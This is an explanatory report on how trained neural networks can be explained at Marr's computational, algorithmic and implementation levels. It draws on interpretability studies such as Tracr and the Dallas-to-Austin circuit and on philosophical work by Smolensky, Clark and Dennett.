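# Explaining neural networks at the algorithmic level when their mechanisms are learned rather than designed

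## What are Marr's levels, and what is a trained network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does by finding and testing the internal parts that cause its behaviour. Researchers often describe this work as reverse engineering. Unlike a pocket calculator, which an engineer designed before it was built, a neural network gets its inner workings from training. People write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, and the finished network writes prose or computer code by means that its makers did not choose and mostly cannot describe.

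Whether anyone could state those means as an algorithm, with definite steps carried out on definite representations, is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one. Much of the vocabulary for the philosophical part comes from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information.

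### Networks and training

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, each layer computes a new list from the one before, and the last list is the output. Researchers call the numbers in the intermediate lists activations. A single unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and its fixed function replaces any negative sum with zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the activation is 0. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

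Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes their two main components. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) use collections of neurons to process information at each token position, and attention layers move information between positions.

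Training starts from weights with more or less random values. The training program feeds the network a passage, reads off the probability p that the network gives to the token that really comes next, and computes a loss, a number that measures how far wrong the output was. For language models the usual loss is −log p (with the natural logarithm), which comes to 0.69 when p is one half and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Calculus then yields, for each weight w, the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight changed. The program moves every weight a little way downhill:

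w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and the loss gradually falls.

People design a network's architecture (the number and kind of layers, and how they connect), write the loss and the rule for updating the weights, and choose the data. Training sets the weights, and thereby the procedures the network carries out. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction, saying that the company's researchers design the rules of training, but "not the specific behaviors that emerge". Lindsey and colleagues compare this to biology, where simple principles of evolution produce complex organisms.

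Anyone who has a trained network's weights can recompute every activation to the last decimal place. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but still do not understand why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. They have one complete description of the network and want a different kind. Marr's levels are an attempt to distinguish these kinds of description.

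### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), Marr explains the levels with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the cash register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register performs addition, which maps the pair (3, 4) to 7. Addition is the right operation because of the rules that charges in a shop should follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing (identity). The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total (commutativity), and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately (associativity). Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall (inverses). Marr holds that these rules together define addition, which is therefore the operation a register should perform.

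Strictly speaking, the four rules do not define addition. Taken purely as algebra, they also fit an operation that cubes two prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root, so that a $3 item and a $4 item would together cost about $4.50. Singling out addition of whole cents requires a further rule, such as that n one-cent items cost n cents. The slip does not damage Marr's point, but it suggests that deriving a function from the demands of a task takes some care, even for a device as simple as a cash register.

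At the algorithmic level, we explain how the cash register gets from input to output by specifying a representation for the numbers and a series of steps that operate on it. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice matters because each notation makes some information easy to get at and other information harder. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds 9.

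The implementation level concerns how a physical device realises those digits and that carrying, for example in wires and transistors.

One function can have several algorithms. A machine might add in decimal throughout, or convert the prices to binary, add them and convert the total back. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an earlier example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The Fast Fourier Transform computes it serially, while methods based on coherent optics compute it in parallel, and the mathematical theory of the transform is the same for both. One algorithm can also have several implementations. A child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left, carrying as needed, may be following the same steps as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's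 wooden construction set. It ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Marr suggested that when two algorithms compute the same function, one can tell from outside which of them a system uses by looking at how it fails. Different algorithms tend to break down in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two successive algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the two eyes' images, from a single computational theory. Experiments on human perception counted against the first as an account of the brain and favoured something like the second.

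In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr's computational level covers why a system computes a function as well as which function it computes. Readers of Marr often leave out the why. Their example is a network of neurons in the brainstem that uses mathematical integration to turn signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. Integration is the right operation because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity over time, so the explanation has to mention eyes as well as neurons. On their reading, a computational theory includes facts about the surroundings in which the mechanism does its job.

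Linguistics already had a similar theory in Noam Chomsky's account of English syntax, which specifies how a sentence breaks down into its grammatical parts but not how a speaker or listener arrives at the breakdown. It is a theory of competence, meaning a speaker's ability considered apart from the conditions that help or hinder its use. Marr writes that Chomsky's notion of a competence theory is "precisely what I mean by a computational theory" for English syntax. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had criticised Chomsky's theory because nobody could make it run on a computer. Marr thought this criticism confused two levels, since formulating the theory and finding algorithms for it are separate tasks, both of them necessary.

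### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

A system may not have a tidy computational theory, and Marr named the two possibilities in his 1977 paper. A problem has a Type 1 theory when one can state what is to be computed, and why, separately from any algorithm for computing it, as with addition and the Fourier transform. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting at the same time, and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

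Marr's candidate for a Type 2 theory is protein folding. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that moves about in a fluid until it settles into a stable shape. Many forces act on the chain, but only a few matter at any given moment, and which few keeps changing. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so if most of them are crucial at one stage or another, it will go wrong. The most promising work Marr knew of included everything, simulating the amino acids, their geometry, their interactions with water and random thermal motion together until the chain came to rest.

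Marr saw "a spectrum of possibilities" between the two types. In a footnote, he explains that physics is often modular, so that under normal conditions one can study electrical forces without considering gravity, but that some processes involve several influences of roughly equal weight.

Finding a Type 1 theory settles whether one exists, but failing to find one does not, because researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Marr worried that large, clumsy programs make this possibility hard to rule out, since the few decisions that matter most are hard to distinguish from the many minor ones that any working program requires. He therefore held that a Type 2 program must at least work, since that might be its only virtue.

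Marr also worried about the opposite mistake. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had proposed a simple, attractive theory of which visual textures people can tell apart, in which two textures look different only if they differ in certain first- or second-order statistics. Julesz then found textures that differ in their second-order statistics but that people cannot distinguish. Marr's own alternative was a collection of rather untidy grouping processes. He concluded that a clean theory can often predict behaviour correctly even when the true explanation is of quite another kind. He applied this conclusion to Chomsky's theory of syntax, which he had just held up as a model. He suggested that English syntax may have only a Type 2 theory, in which case an abstract grammar like Chomsky's approximates what really happens and "may be an illusion".

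Trained networks clearly work, so they do very well by Marr's blunt standard. But we can't infer from this where they fall on the spectrum, because there could still be a cleaner theory of how they work.

### Features, circuits and interventions

To explain a network at the algorithmic level, researchers need units smaller than the whole network and larger than a single multiplication. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents in its activations, sometimes in one neuron and often as a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) treats features as the building blocks of the computation and circuits as the processes by which features interact to produce an output. An intervention is a change researchers make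 to a network's internal values while it runs, to see what those values cause.

One example illustrates all three. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have stored the whole answer during training. The researchers found a circuit in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this circuit. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, taken from a parallel question about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

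The intervention provides most of the evidence here. The researchers had traced the circuit in a replacement model, a more readable network that they trained to imitate the MLP layers of the original, and the two might have worked differently. But when they changed the values inside Claude itself, it gave the capital of California, which is a good reason to think that Claude does pass through a step that represents the state.

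Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found much the same circuit in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of training a second network to imitate them. Their method picked out 257 neurons that mattered for the Dallas question. By hand, they chose the 23 whose descriptions seemed most meaningful, and these fell into six groups that match the earlier ones, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning the groups up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six, all except "state". In most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

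Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion "fuzzy". They looked beyond individual neurons because many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Two papers from late 2026 challenge this view. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly legible. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common,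 but in both cases the neuron promotes the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If these results hold up, the units of a learned algorithm may be easier to find than most of the field had assumed, though researchers would still have to work out the algorithm itself.

### Starting from the mechanism

Marr argued that researchers should first settle what the task is, then work out what function would accomplish it, look for algorithms that compute that function, and only then ask how neurons might carry one of them out. Trying to understand perception by studying only neurons, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The shapes of feathers and wings begin to make sense only after one has learned some aerodynamics.

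Bechtel and Shagrir discuss a thought experiment that favours this order, in which a pocket calculator's keys and display use unfamiliar symbols. Someone who already knows that the calculator adds will discover its algorithm much more easily. They then ask how anyone would learn that it adds. Marr relied on clues from the environment, but they think he overestimated how often such clues are apparent.

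Someone interpreting a trained network starts instead with the finished mechanism. They can inspect every weight and intervene on every activation, which in some respects puts them in a better position than neuroscientists, who have no such complete access to a brain. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but that over the past year the team has shifted towards nearer-term safety work and descriptions at other levels of abstraction.

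The loss specifies a task for the network as a whole, predicting the next token, but not for any particular circuit, so the interpreter lacks a description of the circuit at Marr's top level. In the Dallas example, the researchers could supply the task themselves because they had picked a question they already knew how to solve in two steps, by finding the state and then its capital. OpenAI also chose its tasks by hand, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, and then cut specially trained networks down to the smallest circuits that could still perform them. For much of what a large network does, nobody has a worked solution to compare it with, so the interpreter has to infer the task from the same weights they are using to explain how the network performs it.

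## Can a trained network be explained by a blueprint?

A blueprint is a specification that people use to build a system and can later check the system against. A mechanic repairing a cash register has an advantage over someone interpreting a network, because the manufacturer kept the register's blueprint. If the register charges $12 for two items priced at $15 and $7, the mechanic can look up the part that carries digits from one column to the next and find that a wire has come loose on this machine.

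The blueprint serves three purposes for the mechanic. It shows the parts and how they interact, so the mechanic can find the carrying circuit. It explains why the register has that circuit, because the factory built the register from the drawings. It also sets a standard: if the machine differs from the drawings, the machine is at fault. This report introduces the division, which does not appear in these terms in the work discussed below. It is useful because a single blueprint usually serves all three purposes, but an explanation of a trained network may serve some without the others.

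### A network compiled from a program

A few very small transformers have blueprints. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are in RASP, a language Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that its operations would correspond to the components of a transformer. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into an MLP block. For each position, the other kind selects a set of positions and averages their values, and Tracr turns it into an attention head.

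The main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", the program first marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. At each position, it then averages the marks up to and including that position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
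2. It works out which values each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each node separately into an MLP or attention block, using a library of blocks that the researchers engineered by hand.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to.
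6. It writes out the weight matrices.

For the letter-counting program, the residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark for x, and one holds the fraction. The network has four layers. One MLP layer computes the marks, and one attention layer computes the fractions. The other two do nothing and are there only because the architecture has to start with attention and alternate between attention and MLP layers.

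Here the RASP program does all three jobs of a blueprint. It identifies every working part and explains why the network has it. If someone corrupted a weight and the last output became 0.4, the program would show that the error was in the network. Even the idle layers have an explanation, though it is found in the compiler rather than the program.

A second program in the paper shows a limit of this standard. It sorts numbers by counting, for each one, how many others are smaller. In the sequence 30, 10, 20 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the numbers go to the third, first and second places. But if the sequence contains two 10s, both are assigned the same place and another place stays empty. A network compiled from this program will mis-sort such a sequence even though it follows its blueprint exactly. Comparing the network with the program won't reveal this error, because the program itself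 has to be checked against the task of sorting.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr largely so that researchers could test interpretability methods against known answers. Researchers can run a method on a compiled network and compare the explanation it produces with the original program. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trains a model on them to recover the program from the weights.

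Compiled networks are unusually easy to analyze, however, because each variable has its own directions and each attention head either selects a position or ignores it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes later attempts to make them more realistic. One converts them so that their weights have the same statistical distribution as weights from ordinary training. In another, a collection of 86 programs with compiled networks, a compressed network is trained until interventions on it have the same effects as interventions on the original. Failure on Tracr's networks counts heavily against a method, but success may be due to the networks' simple structure.

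### Taking the program away

What happens to the three jobs when training sets the weights?

A learned mechanism can still be described algorithmically, as a list of parts and their interactions. The clearest evidence comes from work by Friedman and colleagues in 2023, which *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents as the reverse of Tracr. Friedman and colleagues restricted a transformer so tightly that anything it learned would correspond to a program people can read. They then trained it in the usual way, by gradient descent, and converted the result into code that nobody had written beforehand. The code lists the network's parts and their interactions. An ordinary language model has no such restrictions, so a list of its parts is not guaranteed to be complete, exact or short.

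Friedman's code describes the network's parts but doesn't explain why they are there, because the network came from the data, the loss and the course of training, not from the code. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes early experiments that show why the course of training matters. Jeffrey Elman's networks could learn certain problems if they met simple cases first and complex ones later, but not if they met both from the start. A list of a successful network's parts would not reveal that its success depended on the order of the training cases.

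Stich was instead asking which features of such networks are informative about human psychology. On what he calls the modest interpretation, only the finished network is, and training is just a convenient way to program it. On the developmentally realistic interpretation, training also resembles how people learn. Stich doubted this, partly because the standard training method is psychologically unrealistic. That is a fair objection to a theory of how children learn, but it doesn't apply to explaining the network itself, which did get its weights that way. Some researchers go further and propose explaining the training procedure instead of the weights.

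A researcher's description of a trained network can't do the third job, setting a standard. If the description and the network don't match, the description should be corrected, whereas if a Tracr network doesn't match its program, the network should be. Suppose researchers describe a circuit in a trained network as adding with carrying, and the network then gives 12 for 15 + 7. They can say that the answer is wrong by the rules of arithmetic, but not that the circuit failed to carry as it was supposed to, because nobody designed it to carry. Perhaps it never carried on inputs like these, and the description was wrong.

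The one exception is a language model's weight file, which is a blueprint for each running copy of the model, although nobody can read it. The company that runs the model copies the file onto many machines. The file lists each copy's parts and is the reason the copy has them. It is also the standard for checking the copy, which is faulty if any number changed during copying.

### Rules that describe a network without being in it

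Psychologists and philosophers debated much of this in the 1980s and 1990s, when they called neural networks connectionist models. The established approach in cognitive science treated thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules, much as a conventional computer program does. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that such rules can describe what a network does under ideal conditions, although the network does not work by following them.

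Smolensky compares describing a network by rules and symbols to classical mechanics, and describing it by the numerical interactions between its units to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the flight of a ball very accurately, but the particles in the ball obey quantum mechanics, and at small enough scales Newton's laws fail. Smolensky contrasts this relation with the one between a high-level program and its compiled version, which is how a RASP program relates to a Tracr network.

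The main illustration is a small network that Riley and Smolensky built to answer questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance goes up. One set of units represents whether each quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The other units, called knowledge atoms, each stand for a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so "current up, resistance unchanged, voltage up" is an allowed combination, but the same combination with "voltage down" is not.

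To have the network answer a question, the researchers fix the units that represent the known facts and let the others change. A quantity called harmony measures how well the state of the whole network fits the stored combinations. The free units change hundreds of times, with gradually decreasing randomness, as the network searches for a state of high harmony. At a coarser level of description, parts of the answer settle one after another, in roughly the order in which a rule-based program would deduce them.

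If the question has exactly one answer and the search has unlimited time, the network provably reaches the right answer. Under those conditions, Ohm's law and the other circuit laws describe its competence completely. With less time, the chance of error grows. If the question contains contradictory information, the network "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to", as Smolensky puts it, and settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible. A strict logical system could deduce anything from the same contradiction.

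In this network, Ohm's law exists only as many separate combinations spread over the knowledge atoms, so it is not one of the parts. It still explains why those combinations are there, because Riley and Smolensky chose them to fit the laws of circuits. It also sets the standard for a correct answer. Ohm's law therefore does the last two of a blueprint's three jobs but not the first, which is the only one that Friedman's decompiled code does.

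Smolensky also mentions that the circuit network's expertise was built in rather than learned. The example therefore proves only that a network can obey a rule under ideal conditions without containing it, not that training tends to produce such networks. Friedman's transformers show that training can also produce networks that do contain their rules, at least when researchers force it to, so researchers have to check case by case whether a trained network is "Newtonian" in Smolensky's sense.

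Researchers can test Smolensky's account because they have access to the network's internals. The account would gain support if a network's errors under pressure looked like compromises between many weak constraints, and if no single component was responsible for the rule. It would lose support if researchers found a component that applied the rule exactly, on easy and hard inputs alike, so that changing its value changed the answer as the rule requires. The Dallas experiment is a modest example of this second kind of evidence. Swapping the network's representation of the state changed the answer, so the intermediate step is more than a convenient description. But Smolensky never denied that patterns of activity can stand for concepts and affect what happens next, only that a description in terms of concepts alone would be exact. The shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin is the sort of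 thing that makes such a description inexact.

Smolensky says the theory of such networks should also explain where the approximation by rules holds and why. A theorem does this for the circuit network. Nobody has a comparable theorem for a large language model, so any claim that a rule captures its competence needs its own evidence.

### One system or two

Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, distinguishes two ways a network might relate to a theory of its competence. Such a theory describes the structure of a solution, which is shared by a whole class of algorithms. Classical cognitive science expected processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the theory. On that view, people speak grammatically because they know the grammar.

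Connectionists usually reject this expectation. On the account that Clark calls "Newtonian" and credits to Smolensky, the competence theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but knowledge of the theory does not produce that behaviour. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which embodies the knowledge in the competence theory.

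The two accounts can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because both allow for behaviour that mostly follows the rules and sometimes doesn't. Interventions could distinguish them. Suppose a trained network usually adds two-digit numbers correctly. If the rogue account is right, the network should contain a component that represents the carried digit. Switching that component from 0 to 1 should raise the tens digit by one whatever the two numbers are, and removing it should leave answers that are roughly right but often off by ten. If the Newtonian account is right, no such component exists, and damage should make many kinds of answer slightly worse.

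The Dallas circuit looks a little like Clark's rogue arrangement because it has a shortcut alongside the route through Texas. But to fit that arrangement, the route through Texas would also have to embody a rule about capitals. It would need to work for cities, states and capitals in general, and a single question can't establish that.

Smolensky's paper contains something close to a rogue system. It describes how a network that can process language might store verbal instructions as patterns of activity, retrieve them one at a time and carry them out. With practice, the network's weights would come to produce the answer directly, before the slower process of retrieving rules could begin. A language model that writes out its working before it answers does something similar to the slow version. When it writes "carry the 1" and then uses the 1, the rule is in the text itself rather than being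 an observer's idealisation. Researchers can edit the written rule, and if the answer stays the same, the model was not using that rule to produce it.

### Mathematics in place of an algorithm

A network might contain rules, or it might only behave roughly as if it did. A third possibility is that the middle level of explanation should not consist of rules. *Levels of Description in Nonclassical Cognitive Science* (1993) argues that Marr's account of the levels reflects some basic assumptions of classical artificial intelligence, and that connectionism suggests alternatives. Horgan and Tienson (1994), in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, generalise the three levels accordingly. Their top level is transitions between cognitive states, and their bottom level is physical implementation. They replace Marr's middle level, the algorithm, with "mathematical/functional design".

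They fill this middle level with the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how a system moves through the space of its possible states. Smolensky gives a good example. Researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as having a window or containing a toilet. They then built a network with one unit for each feature and computed its connections from statistics of the answers. When they told the network that a room had a ceiling and an oven, it settled into a state in which the room also had a coffee cup and no fireplace. The space of possible states has peaks of harmony, each at the combination of features typical of one kind of room, and the network climbs towards a nearby peak. A kitchen or bathroom is therefore represented by a combination of features rather than by a unit of its own.

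"Climb to the nearest peak" explains a lot about this network without listing rules about kitchens. Nobody designed the peaks, which follow from how people described rooms. This is a respectable explanation at the middle level, and it suits this network better than an algorithm with a variable called "room type" would.

Horgan and Tienson's proposal has a problem, however, when researchers know a network's weights, because the weights already describe the network exactly. If any correct mathematical description counted as the design, every network would have one and the proposal would be trivial. A description would support the proposal only if it were much simpler than the weights and still predicted the effects of interventions, as the peaks in the rooms network seem likely to do. Even such a description would not always be evidence against algorithms. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic,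 for example, use rotations, which can be described as geometry or as a series of steps.

A related paper, *Modelling the noncomputational mind*, which replies to a critic named Litch, makes the more radical claim that transitions between cognitive states might not be tractably computable, meaning computable with reasonable time and resources, even when the underlying mathematical transitions are. Predicting a cognitive transition by running the mathematics requires translating the cognitive state into numbers and then translating the resulting numbers back into a cognitive state, and neither translation is guaranteed to be tractable.

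Computers easily run the mathematics of a trained language model for every token, so if the claim applies to such models, the difficulty must lie in the translations. Researchers attempt a translation when they label a pattern of activity "Texas". If two patterns both deserve that label but lead to different results, a description that mentions only Texas will mispredict some of those results. If better labels kept reducing these errors, that would weaken the claim. Errors that persisted however carefully researchers refined their labels would support it but not prove it, because a better set of labels might still be found.

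### What reverse engineers assume

Interpretability researchers call their work reverse engineering, a term that commits them to an assumption Dennett (1994) describes in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*. He defines reverse engineering as interpreting an artifact through the "design considerations that must have governed its creation". When Raytheon wants to compete with an electronic device made by General Electric (GE), it buys a few, takes them apart and asks why the wires are so heavy or why there are two layers of insulation. Its engineers assume that these questions have answers, or as Dennett puts it, that "GE did nothing in vain". Dennett knows that engineers sometimes leave useless things in their products, but he thinks good design has to be the default assumption because an analysis couldn't begin without it.

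Taken literally, this definition rules out trained networks, since nobody designed any particular circuit, but it can be loosened. Dennett discusses the same difficulty for living things, which evolved without goals set in advance, and points out that biologists have successfully reverse-engineered organs in thousands of cases. This assumes that natural selection and engineering yield the same sort of product, although they work differently. *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* cites Robert Richardson's definition of the method as "inferring adaptive function from structure" and asks whether adaptation needs to be part of it. For a trained network, the counterpart of adaptation is a contribution to lowering the loss. But an interpreter can leave out even that and report only what a part does, such as a neuron promoting the name "John", without a theory of how training put it there.

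Training also differs from evolution in that people set its goal in advance, at least for the network as a whole. Researchers can therefore test the default assumption by removing a part and measuring whether the loss goes up. A part whose removal makes no difference may be a useless leftover, or it may be a backup that takes over only when another part fails.

Dennett's more serious worry is about parts with several functions. Human engineers try to prevent unforeseen side effects by giving each subsystem one function and isolating it from the rest. Evolution has no foresight, so it doesn't design this way and can keep the occasional helpful side effect. Biologists are lucky that a kidney is clearly distinct from a heart, but Dennett thought that cognitive systems were very likely to contain elements with multiple functions, and that reverse engineers who start from a neat specification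 might never find the right design.

Tracr walls off its variables in just this way, by reserving directions in the residual stream for each one. Lindner and colleagues then compressed some of their compiled networks, which makes for a useful test. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to train only a matrix W that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The loss had two terms:

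L = L_out + L_layer

The first term penalises differences in output between the compressed network and the original. The second penalises differences in activations at each layer, so that the compressed network computes in the same way as the original. The compressed networks dropped features that the task didn't need and put less important features into superposition, where they shared directions.

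This result supports the half of the reverse engineer's assumption that says nothing is there in vain, because useless parts did disappear. It undermines the other half, because the remaining parts did not stay separate. However, the experiment concerned tiny programs, and the researchers forced the sharing by limiting the space, so large networks might differ. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once suggests that neurons may be tidier than Dennett would have predicted, at least in what they add to the output.

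### Symbolic at one level and not at another

Recent work revives Smolensky's position with much stronger networks. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) consider three abilities that cognitive scientists took as evidence that people think by manipulating symbols: combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing sentences nobody has produced before, and learning from few examples. Neural networks now do all three to a considerable extent. For instance, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data.

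They use Marr's levels to conclude that if networks without built-in symbols can do these things, people's ability to do them no longer shows that people use symbols at the algorithmic level. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic may still be the right account at the computational level, where they define the problem that both people and networks have to solve. The processes that solve it would then only approximate those systems. For example, both people and language models judge the validity of an argument less accurately when the logical answer conflicts with their knowledge of the world, which would be odd if either simply applied the rules of logic.

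Griffiths and colleagues also point out that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems generated, including natural language, computer code and mathematics. English grammar therefore has much the same role for a language model as Ohm's law has for Smolensky's circuit network. It helps explain the model's abilities and determines which sentences count as mistakes, but this doesn't establish whether the grammar also appears among the model's parts.

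The argument treats neural networks as an example of symbolic behaviour without symbolic processing, but behaviour alone cannot show that the processing is not symbolic. Training might have produced a mechanism that manipulates symbols, in which case the network would not be a counterexample to the older view. Griffiths and colleagues accept this. They allow that a better understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems could support symbols at the algorithmic level, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere between full implementation of a symbolic system and no symbols at all.

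Some of the findings they review look symbolic. When a sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers found a circuit for this task in which some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others inhibit the repeated name, and others copy a name into the output. The copying works largely regardless of what is being copied, which is how a variable behaves in a program. Yet the circuit breaks down when the sentence's syntax changes slightly. English grammar covers both versions of the sentence, so it describes the task equally well in either case, but it is too general to describe this circuit.

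One could respond that the circuit implements a narrower symbolic rule, or that it is a non-symbolic mechanism that happens to include a copying step. More experiments on the circuit might not settle which is right, because the disagreement is partly about what it takes for one system to implement another. Griffiths and colleagues list that question as still open for both philosophers and engineers.

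## Which of Marr's levels do interpretability findings describe?

Researchers have applied Marr's levels to two systems in machine learning. One is the training procedure, which takes in data and produces weights. The other is the trained network, which takes in a prompt or an image and produces an output. "Algorithm" means something different in each case.

### The algorithm that trains and the algorithm that runs

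Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, work through the example of the deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that earn the highest score. At the algorithmic level, it performs Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s, and after each move it corrects the estimate:

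Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The step size is α, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is halfway between 5 and 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is 5.7. In a DQN, a neural network supplies these estimates. Hamrick and Mohamed put the network at the implementation level, along with the optimiser and the store of past moves that the system replays during training.

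Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reply that such an analysis may help with design decisions but is "orthogonal" to what the trained network represents and how it works. They are right, because the Q-learning rule is no longer needed once training ends. The trained network takes in a screen and outputs a value for each joystick movement. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, Q-learning could have produced a network that works out where the ball will land, or one that matches the screen to arrangements that went well in the past.

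The placements also shift within Hamrick and Mohamed's own approach. When they analyse the DQN's visual system by itself, the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, moves up a level to become the algorithm, and the hardware that runs it becomes the implementation. They expect some readers to disagree with their placements, and they welcome this because it exposes hidden assumptions.

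| Level | Training the game player | The visual system alone | The trained player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Choose actions that maximise reward | Turn an image into a compact description that ignores shifts in position | Give each joystick movement a value that reflects the score it leads to |
| Algorithmic | Q-learning | A convolutional network | The representations and steps that training produced, which might include the ball's path |
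| Implementation | The network, the optimiser and the store of past moves | The processors that run the network | Weights and activations |

The last column follows Davies and Khakzar, and its middle entry is a placeholder. They point out that without some interpretation, one can only say that the representations are the activations and the algorithm is the network's entire calculation. That is correct but trivial, since it doesn't help anyone find out whether the network tracks the ball. They divide the interpretation needed into semantic interpretation, which means finding what properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which means finding what operations it performs on them. Marr put both at one level, but the division is useful because researchers often know what a network represents without knowing how it uses those representations.

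### What is a language model's task?

A DQN has much the same goal in training and in play, but choosing a computational-level description is harder for language models. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from next-token prediction because people wrote this objective and understand it well. The objective has also helped researchers predict some of the models' errors.

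He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, agree that a network's builders technically specify its computational aims. But they note that large models have abilities well beyond the explicit task, and they think it makes sense to study these separately. They compare this to how neuroscientists distinguish different behaviours and abilities, even though in evolutionary terms the brain's only objective is to help produce more offspring.

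For chat models, next-token prediction isn't even the whole objective, since companies go on to train them with human feedback.

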